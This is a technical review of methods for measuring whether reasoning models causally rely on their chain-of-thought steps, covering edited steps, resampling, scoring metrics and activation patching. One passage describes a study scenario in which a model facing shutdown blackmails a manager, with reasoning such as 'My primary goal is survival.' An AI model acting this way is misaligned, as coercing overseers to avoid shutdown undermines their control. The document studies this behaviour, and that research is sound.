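Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false steps into chains and let the model continue. They used steps that restate the answer options, because these should affect the answer. One version shifts every option by one letter, so a model that accepts the step should change its answer from A to B. Another adds an error to the option the model had chosen, so the model should pick a different one.

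They wrote each insertion in two styles. A "continue" step reads like ordinary forward reasoning, and a "backtrack" step reads like a revision of earlier reasoning. Another language model then judged whether the tested model had openly corrected the false step or followed it. They counted the response as faithful if the model corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion as predicted.

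The style of the step made a large difference. On GPQA-Diamond, QwQ-32B responded faithfully to 40% of the shifted options presented as continue steps and 69% of those presented as backtrack steps. Across six models, two datasets and both kinds of error, backtrack steps had the higher rate in 21 of 24 comparisons. The false information was meant to be the same in both styles, so a low score on one style may reflect the phrasing more than whether the model uses its chain. The origin of the chain mattered less. Average rates on the models' own chains were within 10% (relative) of those on chains borrowed from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

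Reasoning models can also recompute the answer after the chain ends, because they often write an explanation before the final answer. Xiong and colleagues replaced the conclusion of the chain and compared answers with and without this explanation. For most models, about 30% of answers on GPQA-Diamond differed between the two conditions. To test whether the chain controls the answer, a tester should therefore force the answer immediately after the chain or count the explanation among the later steps.

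*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) placed a whole flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, each leading to a particular wrong answer. The benchmark has 7,186 of them across seven tasks, and the researchers tested 12 open models. They included only cases where the flawed argument led to a different conclusion from the model's normal one, since otherwise an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the argument had any effect.

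To pass, a model had to be consistent throughout its text, giving an explicit reason for any change of position. The flawed argument also had to change either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer. The models failed on 49.7% of items, mostly because of inconsistency. In a typical failure, the chain starts with a flawed argument for 22, and the model answers 18 without pointing out the error. Models passed 24% of the time on code and 28% on mathematics, compared with 70% on legal questions.

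Silent corrections are good evidence that something other than the inserted argument produced the answer, but they don't show that the model would ignore a chain it had generated itself. The pass rate is also a poor measure of reliance because its second condition fails open corrections as well as silent ones. If a model writes "that subtraction is wrong, 16-3-4 is 9" and returns to 18, neither conclusion has changed from the normal run, so the response fails under the paper's formula even though it identifies the error in the inserted argument. A test of causal reliance works best if it counts open corrections, silent corrections and adopted errors separately.

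Han and colleagues also explain why this kind of test is difficult with closed models. Providers often check that nobody has edited the reasoning text. When the team put the flawed argument into an ordinary message instead, models frequently treated it as something the user had said. The deletion test has a similar problem because Basu and Chakraborty presented the remaining steps in a new prompt. Their results may partly reflect how a model treats reasoning supplied by someone else.

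### Would the model have written that?

One objection to all hand edits is that the altered text is unlike anything the model would write. A capable model almost never writes "16-3-4=11", so when this line appears in its chain, it may give the line less weight, ignore it or start checking everything. The tester is then measuring how the model responds to unusual text.

Resampling avoids this because the model writes the replacement itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. These chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence $S_i$, they had the model finish the chain 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, writing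 another sentence $T_i$ in its place.

The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p' \| p] = \sum_a p'(a)\,\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

$A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the final answer with the new one. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ removes runs in which the new sentence means nearly the same thing as the original, according to a program that compares sentence meanings. Suppose the model answers 18 in 90% of runs and 22 in 10% with the original sentence, but gives each answer half the time with a different sentence. The importance is then $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. If the model gives each answer as often as before, the importance is 0.

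Under resampling, sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack had the highest importance, while calculations and recalled facts scored lower. With forced answers on the same chains, calculations caused the largest shifts. The two results are compatible. Once a model has written "First find how many eggs are left", the line "16-3-4=9" follows almost inevitably. Resampling therefore assigns importance to the plan, which could have been different, whereas forced answers assign it to the line where the number first appears.

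Resampling can't replace hand corruption for testing whether the answer is computed from a particular value. If the model writes "16-3-4=9" in all 100 runs, the filter removes every run and leaves nothing to compare. If the model writes something else first, it may still calculate the 9 one line later, so a low score doesn't mean that it ignores the number. The filter is also poorly suited to arithmetic because it compares general meaning, and by that measure "16-3-4=9" and "16-3-4=11" are very similar.

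Removed content can come back later in the chain, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the content of a sentence stayed out, and counted how many rounds this took. They then calculated importance using only the runs without that content. In their main test case, a model finds out that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some chains lead to blackmail, and some of these contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." In four reasoning models, such sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences were more important, whereas all types of sentence had looked about equally important with the simpler measure from Bogdan and colleagues.

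They also compared hand edits directly with resampled ones by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts. These sentences came from a person, from another chain, or from the model itself at the point of insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. The difference in final decisions was much larger. Handwritten sentences barely changed the blackmail rate, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail.

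A failed hand edit is therefore weak evidence that a chain has no influence. It is less clear that the handwritten sentences had less effect because they were unnatural. They were also generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas a resampled sentence can respond to the particular plan in the chain. The resampled sentences may have worked better because they were more relevant.

The pattern also doesn't hold in mathematics, where 9.2% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Handwritten sentences also changed the direction of the reasoning more often (65% against 55%). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Hand edits therefore seem defensible for chains like the one about Janet's eggs, as long as the tester measures how much of their effect comes from the editing itself.

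### Controls for a sound test

A changed answer is evidence that the model causally relies on a step's relevant content only if similar edits that preserve that content change the answer less often.

A paraphrase changes a step's words but keeps its meaning. If paraphrasing changes the answer as often as corrupting the step does, the model is reacting to the edit itself rather than to the change in meaning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) applied seven kinds of edit to several open reasoning models. The models generally recovered, but paraphrasing lowered their accuracy because it suppressed expressions of doubt, which help these models recover from errors. Lanham and colleagues had paraphrased chains without harm, but those chains came from an older model and were only a few sentences long. A paraphrase of a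 reasoning model's chain should therefore keep every expression of doubt, such as "Wait" or "I'm not sure".

Corrupting an irrelevant detail is a closer match for corrupting a value. If the chain contains "On day 1, 16-3-4=9", the tester can change the 1 to a 3. This also replaces a number in the same line, but the answer should stay at 18. Suppose the relevant corruption changes 60% of answers and the irrelevant one changes 15%. Only the 45-point difference is evidence that the step's content matters.

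If the test cuts off the steps after the altered one, the unaltered chain has to stop at the same point. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the error with the effect of losing the rest of the chain. If the model instead rewrites the later steps after the altered one, it should also rewrite them after the unaltered step, with the same sampling settings and number of runs.

The altered step should also be about as long as the original and not much more surprising to the model, as measured by perplexity. For a step with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, perplexity is

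$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(w_k \mid \text{everything before } w_k)\Big).$$

If the model assigns every token a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. If it assigns the false "11" in a seven-token step a probability of 0.001 and the other six tokens probabilities near 1, the perplexity rises to about 2.7. In a 40-token step, the same error would raise it only to about 1.2. A perplexity limit is therefore much looser for long steps, and it is safer to check the probability of the altered token as well.

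Ye and colleagues filter their corruptions in a similar way, but strict limits would make the test overstate causal reliance. A false number is improbable under the model because the model predicts the right one. If the tester discards all improbable corruptions, the remaining errors are those to which the model gives a higher probability, and it is more likely to follow the text in those cases. A moderate limit, combined with irrelevant corruptions that are equally improbable, avoids much of this bias. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee a natural edit. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent choose insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, and these insertions still had less effect than resampled sentences.

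Finally, the tester should read some of the raw answers. In Basu and Chakraborty's news-sorting task, the program that extracted the answers at first picked up category names that Claude had mentioned in passing. Because of this error, Claude's accuracy appeared to be 27%, and deleting a step appeared to change 73% of its answers. After they fixed the program, the figures were 86% and 3.5%. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same task, 36% accuracy and 76% changed answers, resemble the faulty figures for Claude and would need the same check before anyone took them as a sign that Gemini relies on its steps.

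## Scoring how much the answer changes

A model that reads the incorrect step "16-3-4=11" may still answer 18, even if its probability for 18 falls from 0.99 to 0.60. Counting changed answers would miss this large drop in probability. Most published tests use one of four scores: how often the answer changes, how often it changes to the predicted new answer, how far the log-probability of the original answer falls, or how far the logit margin falls. The logit margin is the logit of the correct answer's token minus that of the highest-scoring alternative.

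### Counting changed answers

The flip rate is the share of altered chains that lead to a different final answer. It requires only the text of the answer, so it works even when a model's probabilities are unavailable. But it misses every effect too small to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this for experiments on hidden states, and the warning also applies to edited text. When several things contribute to an answer, a score with a threshold can make an important one look irrelevant, or attribute the whole change to the one that happened to push the result past the threshold.

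The flip rate also mixes right answers that become wrong with wrong answers that become right. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) uses medical questions and defines a separate rate for each kind of change. For questions the model originally got right, the damage rate is the average share of steps whose removal makes the answer wrong. For questions it originally got wrong, the rescue rate is the average share of steps whose removal makes the answer right.

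The paper also subtracts the second rate from the first. The difference is easy to misread because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, with a damage rate of 5% and a rescue rate of 20%. The difference is -15 points, which seems to show that removing steps helps, but removing a step breaks an average of 4.5 of the 90 right answers and repairs only 2 of the 10 wrong ones. There is no reason to subtract when measuring causal reliance, because a repaired answer depended on the removed step just as much as a broken one did.

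Some flips are evidence against reliance on the chain. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines reasoning models that change their answers under adversarial pressure. Sometimes the reasoning goes wrong, and sometimes the chain still reaches the right answer but the model outputs a different one. Both cases count equally toward the flip rate, so if the model writes its own later steps after an alteration, the tester should record the chain's conclusion as well as the final answer.

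Counting only flips to the predicted answer, such as 22 in the egg problem, excludes most changes that come from confusion. It also misses some cases where the model does rely on the step, such as when it uses the 11 but miscalculates 11x2 as 24. If the model answers 22 in 3% of runs from the clean chain, only the excess over that 3% baseline counts as an effect.

### Log-probability and saturation

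Graded scores pick up effects that leave the answer unchanged. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replaced one step at a time with an irrelevant fact in the same style and measured the fall in the log-probability of the original answer $a$:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, c) - \log p(a \mid q, c^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the clean chain, and $c^{(i)}$ is the chain with step $i$ replaced. A score of 3 means the original answer has become $e^3$ (about 20) times less likely.

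The score depends heavily on what happens to the later steps. For a Qwen3-8B model without LIFT training, the average score on GSM8K was 0.58 when the model rewrote the later steps and 0.43 when the researchers kept them. When the researchers deleted the step and everything after it, the average was 3.47. Scores from tests that treat the later steps differently are therefore not comparable.

The fall in log-probability has no upper limit, so a few disrupted runs can dominate an average. Swaroop and colleagues found that text with scores above 8 was typically incoherent and left it out of their training data. They also left out text with scores below 0.5, where the model had typically ignored the replaced step or corrected itself.

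At the other end, the score saturates because a large change in the logits barely changes an answer's probability when it is already close to 1. The table shows the effect of reducing the margin by two logits from different starting points. It assumes that only the correct answer and one rival have appreciable probability, so the probability of the correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$.

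| Margin, clean to altered | Does the answer change? | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 10 | No | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 5 to 3 | No | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 1 to -1 | Yes | 0.462 | 1.000 |
| -3 to -5 | No (already wrong) | 0.041 | 1.958 |

The choice of score can also change which part of the input seems to matter. In an experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the last token of the subject's name stood out by a factor of 4.33 when measured by probability, but only 1.22 by logit difference.

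Saturation complicates one of the examples in *LIFT*. A Qwen3-4B model was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. It wrote four steps, and replacing any of them gave a score that was zero to 11 digits. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the answer was predetermined, which is plausible for such an easy question, but exact zeros can also come from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a log-probability rounds to zero once the margin exceeds about 17, so a fall in the margin from 25 to 18 would leave the score at zero.

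Scores that compare whole answer distributions have a similar problem. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used KL divergence, as Bogdan and colleagues did for resampled answers. They compared a model's normal answer distribution with the one it produces when they block the answer from attending to the chain, and separately with the one it produces when they block the question. In a model trained to repair code, the score for blocking the question depended strongly on how uncertain the model was about its answer, but did not rise or fall steadily with that uncertainty.

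If the model is almost certain to answer 18 in the normal run, the KL divergence is roughly $-\log p'(18)$, where $p'$ is the probability in the other run. If the other run gives a different answer with near certainty, $p'(18)$ might be $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-8}$. The KL divergence would then be about 9.2 or 18.4, even though the answer has changed in both cases.

Jia and colleagues also compared two models and found that the KL score for blocking the chain was higher for the one that acknowledged hints less often. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because acknowledging a hint is a sign of faithfulness rather than causal reliance.

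As a more stable alternative, they recommend dividing the answer's sensitivity to tiny changes in the vectors of the chain's tokens by its sensitivity to such changes across all tokens. Sensitivity to every token shrinks as the model becomes certain, so the division cancels much of the saturation. But the answer may respond quite differently to a larger change, such as replacing 9 with 11.

### Why the logit margin saturates less

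A transformer's components add their outputs to the hidden state, and the logits are a nearly linear function of the final hidden state. A component that adds two logits in favour of 18 therefore does so whether the margin was 1 or 12. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most when scores disagree, though they recommend computing several scores. This difference can be computed without raw logits, because it equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities.

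The margin can also shrink because an alteration disrupts the model's output and flattens its probabilities, even if no particular answer gains. The rival can change between runs too. If it is "17" after the clean chain and a line break after the altered one, part of the change in the margin reflects format. The tester can guard against both problems by fixing the rival in advance, so that the margin is always between 18 and the predicted 22, and by checking whether 22 became more likely or 18 only became less likely.

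### NLDD as a percentage of the margin

Ye and colleagues built their score, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), on the logit margin. They corrupt one step, delete the later ones and compare the margin with that of the clean chain. The calculation has three parts:

$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sigma(z_k), \qquad LD = \frac{m}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}$$

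Ye and colleagues calculate the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the logits $z_k$ across the whole vocabulary at the final token of each of $M$ clean chains. $S$ is the average of these standard deviations. $LD$ is the margin $m$ divided by $S$, and NLDD is the percentage by which $LD$ falls when the step changes.

The purpose of $S$ is to make models with different logit scales comparable. But $S$ is one fixed number per model, so it cancels:

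$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}}/S - m_{\text{altered}}/S}{|m_{\text{clean}}|/S} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

NLDD is the percentage loss of the raw margin, and $S$ does no normalizing. If all of one model's logits are twice as large as another's, the two get the same NLDD because NLDD divides by the clean margin. A fall in the margin from 8 to 2 and a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 both score 75, so the score is not sensitive to how confident the model is in absolute terms, although Ye and colleagues also argue that a fixed $S$ keeps it sensitive.

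Dividing by the clean margin removes only proportional differences in scale. Gemma 2, one of the three models Ye and colleagues tested, caps its logits with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which compresses large values more than small ones. A margin of 8 between uncapped logits of 30 and 22 shrinks to 4.1, while the same margin between 12 and 4 shrinks only to 7.4. They acknowledge that they assume proportional effects here.

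Four cases show how to read the score:

| Clean margin | Altered margin | NLDD | Answer after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 75 | Still correct |
| 4 | 6.1 | -52.5 | Still correct |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | Tie with the strongest rival |
| 0.2 | -1.8 | 1000 | Wrong |

If the clean answer is correct, a score of 100 means that the corruption left the correct token tied with another token, not that the model relies completely on the step. The correct token still leads at any score below 100 and has been overtaken at any score above it. A negative score means that the margin grew after the corruption, so a model that was right before and is more confident afterwards could score -52.5.

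*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a similar, earlier score. It measures the fractional decrease in the logit difference after replacing hidden states, and prefers this to counting flips. Research on model components uses a related score, the percentage of the logit difference that a set of components recovers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that this percentage can be negative or exceed 100. When the clean margin is positive, NLDD is 100 minus the percentage of the margin that remains, so it has no fixed limits either.

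### Averages of ratios

A two-logit loss scores 17 when the clean margin is 12, 200 when it is 1, and 1000 when it is 0.2, so problems on which the model was nearly undecided can dominate the average. Suppose corrupting a step has no effect on nine problems with a clean margin of 8, but lowers the margin on a tenth problem from 0.2 to -1.8. The mean NLDD is 100, the same as if every problem had ended in a tie, although nine of the ten margins did not change.

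Ye and colleagues exclude problems where $LD_{\text{clean}}$ is smaller than 0.000001 in absolute value. This prevents division by zero but does almost nothing about instability, because small clean margins such as 0.2 are still far above the cutoff. They also ran the models in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which two logits between 16 and 32 are either equal or at least 0.125 apart. In that range, the cutoff removes only exact ties.

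The averages can be imprecise. In their GSM8K results, the mean for two of the three models was about 96, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70 to 120. The interval may be this wide because some clean margins are small, because some answers flipped while others were unaffected, or both. The distribution of individual scores would help distinguish these causes.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same instability in a score for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that carry out a task. The score is the gap between the circuit's effect and the full model's effect, divided by the full model's effect, so 0 is perfect. For one sentence, the score rose from 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections to about 80 for larger circuits, which should have matched the model better. Extreme scores usually occurred where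 the full model's effect was close to zero. The gap itself tended to be larger where the full model's effect was large, so the extreme scores didn't indicate unusually bad circuits.

A more stable summary divides the totals:

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i (m_{i,\text{clean}} - m_{i,\text{altered}})}{\sum_i m_{i,\text{clean}}}$$

In the example with ten problems, the total loss is 2 out of 72.2, or 2.8%. This figure gives the most weight to problems where the model was confident, so it can hide a large effect on the others. Reporting the median NLDD and the flip rate as well can reveal such an effect. To compare models, the purpose for which Ye and colleagues introduced $S$, a tester can also report the fall in margin divided by $S$ but not by the clean margin. With $S = 2$, the fall from 8 to 2 then scores 3 and the fall from 0.2 to -1.8 scores 1.

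### Numbers with more than one token

For GSM8K, Ye and colleagues calculate the margin only at the first token of the answer. Whether this is enough depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers make every digit a separate token, and others group up to three digits into one token.

If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, 18 and 14 both start with the token "1". When an altered step changes the model's answer from 18 to 14, as when she bakes with 6 eggs instead of 4, NLDD could therefore be close to zero even though the answer changed as predicted. A change to 22 would register, because "2" would become more likely than "1". Both changes would register with a tokenizer that keeps "18" whole, so two models that behave identically could get different scores.

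Before using a first-token score, a tester should run each model's tokenizer on the correct answers and the predicted new ones, exactly as they appear in the output. If the answer line reads "\$18", the first token may be the dollar sign, which says nothing about the number. Putting the dollar sign in the text that prompts the answer solves this. The tester can then restrict the test to problems where the two answers differ in their first token, or score the complete numbers:

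$$D = \log p(\text{"18"}) - \log p(\text{"22"})$$

The log-probability of a complete number is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The sum should include the token that ends the answer, since otherwise the probability of "18" includes the probability of "180". The fall in $D$ from the clean to the altered chain measures how far the model has moved towards the answer that follows from the altered step.

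### The True-Thinking Score

All these scores compare a clean chain with one altered version, so a step scores low if earlier steps already supply the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, address this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them. They alter a step by adding a random offset between −3 and 3 to its numbers, or delete it if it has none. They then cut the chain after the step, add "The final result is" and record the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full chain.

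Write $c$ for the earlier steps, $s$ for the step under test, and $c'$ and $s'$ for their altered versions. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the mean of two absolute differences:

$$\text{necessity} = p(c, s) - p(c, s'), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(c', s) - p(c', s')$$

$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{necessity}| + |\text{sufficiency}|\big)$$

Here, a single step is sufficient to the extent that it supports the answer when the steps before it contain errors. Yu and colleagues instead define sufficiency as a property of a whole chain.

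For the second step of the egg problem, the probabilities of 18 might be:

| Earlier step | After "9x2=18" | After "8x3=20" |
|---|---|---|
| "16-3-4=9" (intact) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| "15-5-3=11" (altered) | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Necessity is 0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.60 - 0.10 = 0.50, so the score is 0.275. Judged by necessity alone, the step would seem to hardly matter.

Zhao and colleagues take absolute values to measure how much a step influences the model, whether it helps or harms. A more serious limitation is that a step can score high on sufficiency just by stating the answer. After "9x2=18", the model may copy the 18 without doing the multiplication. Such copying might partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

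Most steps had very low scores. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or lower. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with nearly 30% for the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations.

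They then deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains and had the model answer from the remaining steps. Deleting the lowest-scoring half preserved most of its accuracy on MATH, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it, so the score ranks steps usefully. As in other deletion tests, though, the remaining steps often state the answer, and the model may have needed the deleted steps to write the remaining ones.

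The pruned chains also worked as training data. After training on 300 of them, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. That is a reduction of about a third. The paper calls it a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K, length fell from 349 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

### Does a score below 0.005 show that a step is decorative?

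A low TTS can mean that the model did not use the step, but the score is also low if the model already gives the answer a probability near one, because no alteration then changes that probability much. It is also low if the reasoning is cut off too early for the model to finish the problem in one pass. The probability of the answer is then close to zero in all four conditions, even if the whole solution depends on the step.

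The threshold also corresponds to very different changes in the logits, depending on the starting probability. With two possible answers, a fall in probability from 0.500 to 0.495 lowers the logit margin by 0.02, while a fall from 0.999 to 0.994 lowers it by 1.8. In one of the paper's examples of a decorative step, Nemotron3-Nano checks a trigonometric result. Altering the check while leaving the earlier steps intact changes the probability of the model's answer by only 6.4 × 10⁻¹². A fall in margin from 30 to about 25.8 would produce a change of that size. The check made no practical difference to the answer, but the model may still have processed it.

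Other cutoffs would be just as defensible. When Zhao and colleagues themselves used steps to steer the model's hidden states, those scoring below 0.03 were hardly distinguishable from those scoring zero. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) set a much higher cutoff for calling a step consequential. They had Qwen3 models finish each chain 50 times from every step and measured how often the models reached the original answer. A step counts as consequential only if, given the sampling noise, there is at least a 95% probability that it changes this rate by more than 0.1. In one chain, a general remark that there might be an error in the setup did not change the rate, while a similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 0.52 to 0.94.

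Many steps could score between the two cutoffs, which come from different tests, and so count as neither decorative nor consequential. Resampling could not realistically be used to apply the lower cutoff, because measuring a difference of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.0025 would take about 80,000 completions from each point when the rate is near 50%. Du and colleagues also point out that a step can score low because the answer is overdetermined, meaning that the model would reach it through many different continuations.

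Small effects can also add up, as they did in the hint-following chains that Macar and colleagues studied. If each of 200 steps raised the probability of the answer by 0.004, every step would look negligible, but together they would raise it by 0.8. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smallest Qwen3 model when it reasoned at length. Among the responses that ended in a wrong answer, 59% moved towards that answer gradually, and only 24% had a single step that accounted for at least half of the rise.

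## Replacing hidden states at the step

A text edit leaves a visible error such as "16-3-4=11" that the model can detect, and it doesn't show where in the model the step takes effect. Activation patching leaves the text alone and replaces hidden states. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies hidden states from one run (the donor) into the other, and checks how the output changes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives two other names for the method, causal tracing and interchange intervention.

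### A patch in the egg problem

The tester first needs a donor run in which the step contains a different value. If the question says 15 eggs instead of 16, the model writes "15-3-4=8", which is correct for that question. The patch then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the donor question and save the hidden states at the token "8".
2. Run it on the original question up to and including "16-3-4=9".
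3. At one layer, replace the hidden state at the "9" with the saved one for the "8".
4. Let the model write the rest, with the text still reading 9.
5. Compare the answer with 16, which is what 8 eggs at $2 each would earn.

In symbols, the third step is $h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \tilde h_i^{(\ell)}$, where $i$ is the position of the "9", $\ell$ is the layer and the tilde marks the donor run. If the model writes "8x2=16" and answers 16, it took the number from the patched state. If it still answers 18, it got the value from somewhere else. Any other answer suggests that the patch disrupted the computation. The donor uses 8 rather than 11 because some tokenizers split 11 into two tokens, and the two spans would not line up.

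The effect of a patch depends on the layer where it is made. A patch at layer $\ell$ changes only what later tokens read in the layers above it, and in the lower layers they still read the clean 9. A patch before the first layer is equivalent to editing the token in the text. After the last layer, no later token can attend to the patched state. The effect therefore has to fade with depth even if the model relies on the step completely, so a null result at one late layer is only weak evidence that the model ignores the step. A tester should try layers throughout the model.

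Three controls are useful. Placing the "8" state at an unrelated token tests whether the position matters. Patching in a 9 from a different problem (17 eggs, of which she eats 4 and bakes with 4) should leave the answer at 18, so any change would come from mixing two runs. Patching after the answer should not change it.

The patch has two advantages over a text edit. It shows at which tokens and layers the model picks up the value, and the patched hidden state is less likely to contain signs of an arithmetic mistake, because the donor's 8 was correct in its own run. But like a text edit, the patch can't show which of the two routes to 18 the model used in the clean run, because the routes give different answers only after an intervention.

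### When a patch misleads

A patch can miss real reliance when later tokens have already copied the information. If the tokens after the 9 copied its value in layer 5, a patch at layer 20 replaces a state that no later token uses. Keeping the line "9x2=18" in place can also hide reliance, as it can with a text edit.

A patch can also produce an effect that isn't evidence of how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push hidden states away from those the model normally produces. This may be harmless, but the unusual state can activate parts of the network that natural inputs never activate together. The output may then change in the expected direction through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

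*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, includes a check for such states. It collects hidden states $a$ from normal runs, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and flags a patched state if

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)} > 2.$$

This threshold is much too low for a whole hidden state. For vectors with $d$ dimensions, the average of $D^2$ over natural states is $d$, so a typical state with 4,096 dimensions has a $D$ of about 64. Setting the threshold from normal runs that the tester didn't use to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would be safer. Even then, the check would miss the kind of mixture in the egg example, because the donor's "8" is a natural state even though it creates an unnatural run with 9 in the lower layers and 8 in the upper ones.

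### Lookup chains with a known target

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues patched hidden states in arithmetic chains such as "B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B" in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), a later version of the probing study described above. Patching the chain could change the final answer, but patching the problem statement after the model had written the chain did not. Each step depended on the one before it. If the model causally relied on its steps in the egg problem, we would expect the same pattern there.

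Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a stricter criterion, requiring the answer to change to one particular target. Each of their prompts lists facts about made-up words ("The r of X is Y") and asks the model to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing one step for each. For every step, they built a donor prompt with one fact changed, so the step names a different entity. The clean prompt also contains the facts needed to get from that entity to a new final answer. They used only problems that the model had solved in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B.

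The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Intervention | Answers that changed to the target |
|---|---|
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch the step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the answer | 0% |

Replacing hidden states at the step had a much larger effect than replacing them at a random position, which is strong evidence that the model uses the names it has written. The effect was gone by layer 20 of 36, presumably because information about the name had already passed to later tokens in the lower layers.

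Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% as the most that patching could achieve and say that the steps reach about 96% of it. But the figures give lower percentages, 93% (76.9/83) at layer 8 and 94% at layer 4.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate at its best middle layer was 54.8%, and it fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps become mere narration as problems get harder. A simpler explanation is that the model may make mistakes after the patch. When an early step is patched, the model still has to complete the remaining steps correctly to reach the target, and it failed on more than half of the original problems. Such mistakes would also lower the rate under text editing, which was only 9 to 19 points higher at each length, so at most 49% on six-step problems. Counting how many answers changed to something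 other than the target, separately for each length, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Does text editing overstate reliance?

The paper's main claim is that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. On matched cases, the text edit succeeded 11.4 percentage points more often than the patch at layer 8. In 111 cases only the text edit changed the answer to the target, and in 14 only the patch did. This imbalance is too large to be due to chance, but it might be due to a weakness in the patch.

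Patching the prompt fact shows that such a weakness exists. The words are made up, so the model can learn the fact only from the prompt, and changing the fact should nearly always change the answer. The patch changed the answer in only 83% of cases. If patches to the steps fail equally often for the same reasons, the corrected rate is 76.9/0.83, or about 93%, which is higher than the 88.2% for text editing. This removes the gap, but the correction is crude because the model writes the whole chain after a patch to the prompt and only the remaining steps after a patch to a step.

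A patch might fail even if the model relies on the step, for at least two reasons. First, the names have up to three tokens, and the patch cuts off part of the span if the old and new names differ in length. Second, the old name remains readable in the layers below the patch, so a patch at layer 8 detects reliance on the step if the model reads it in layer 10 but not if the model reads it in layer 3.

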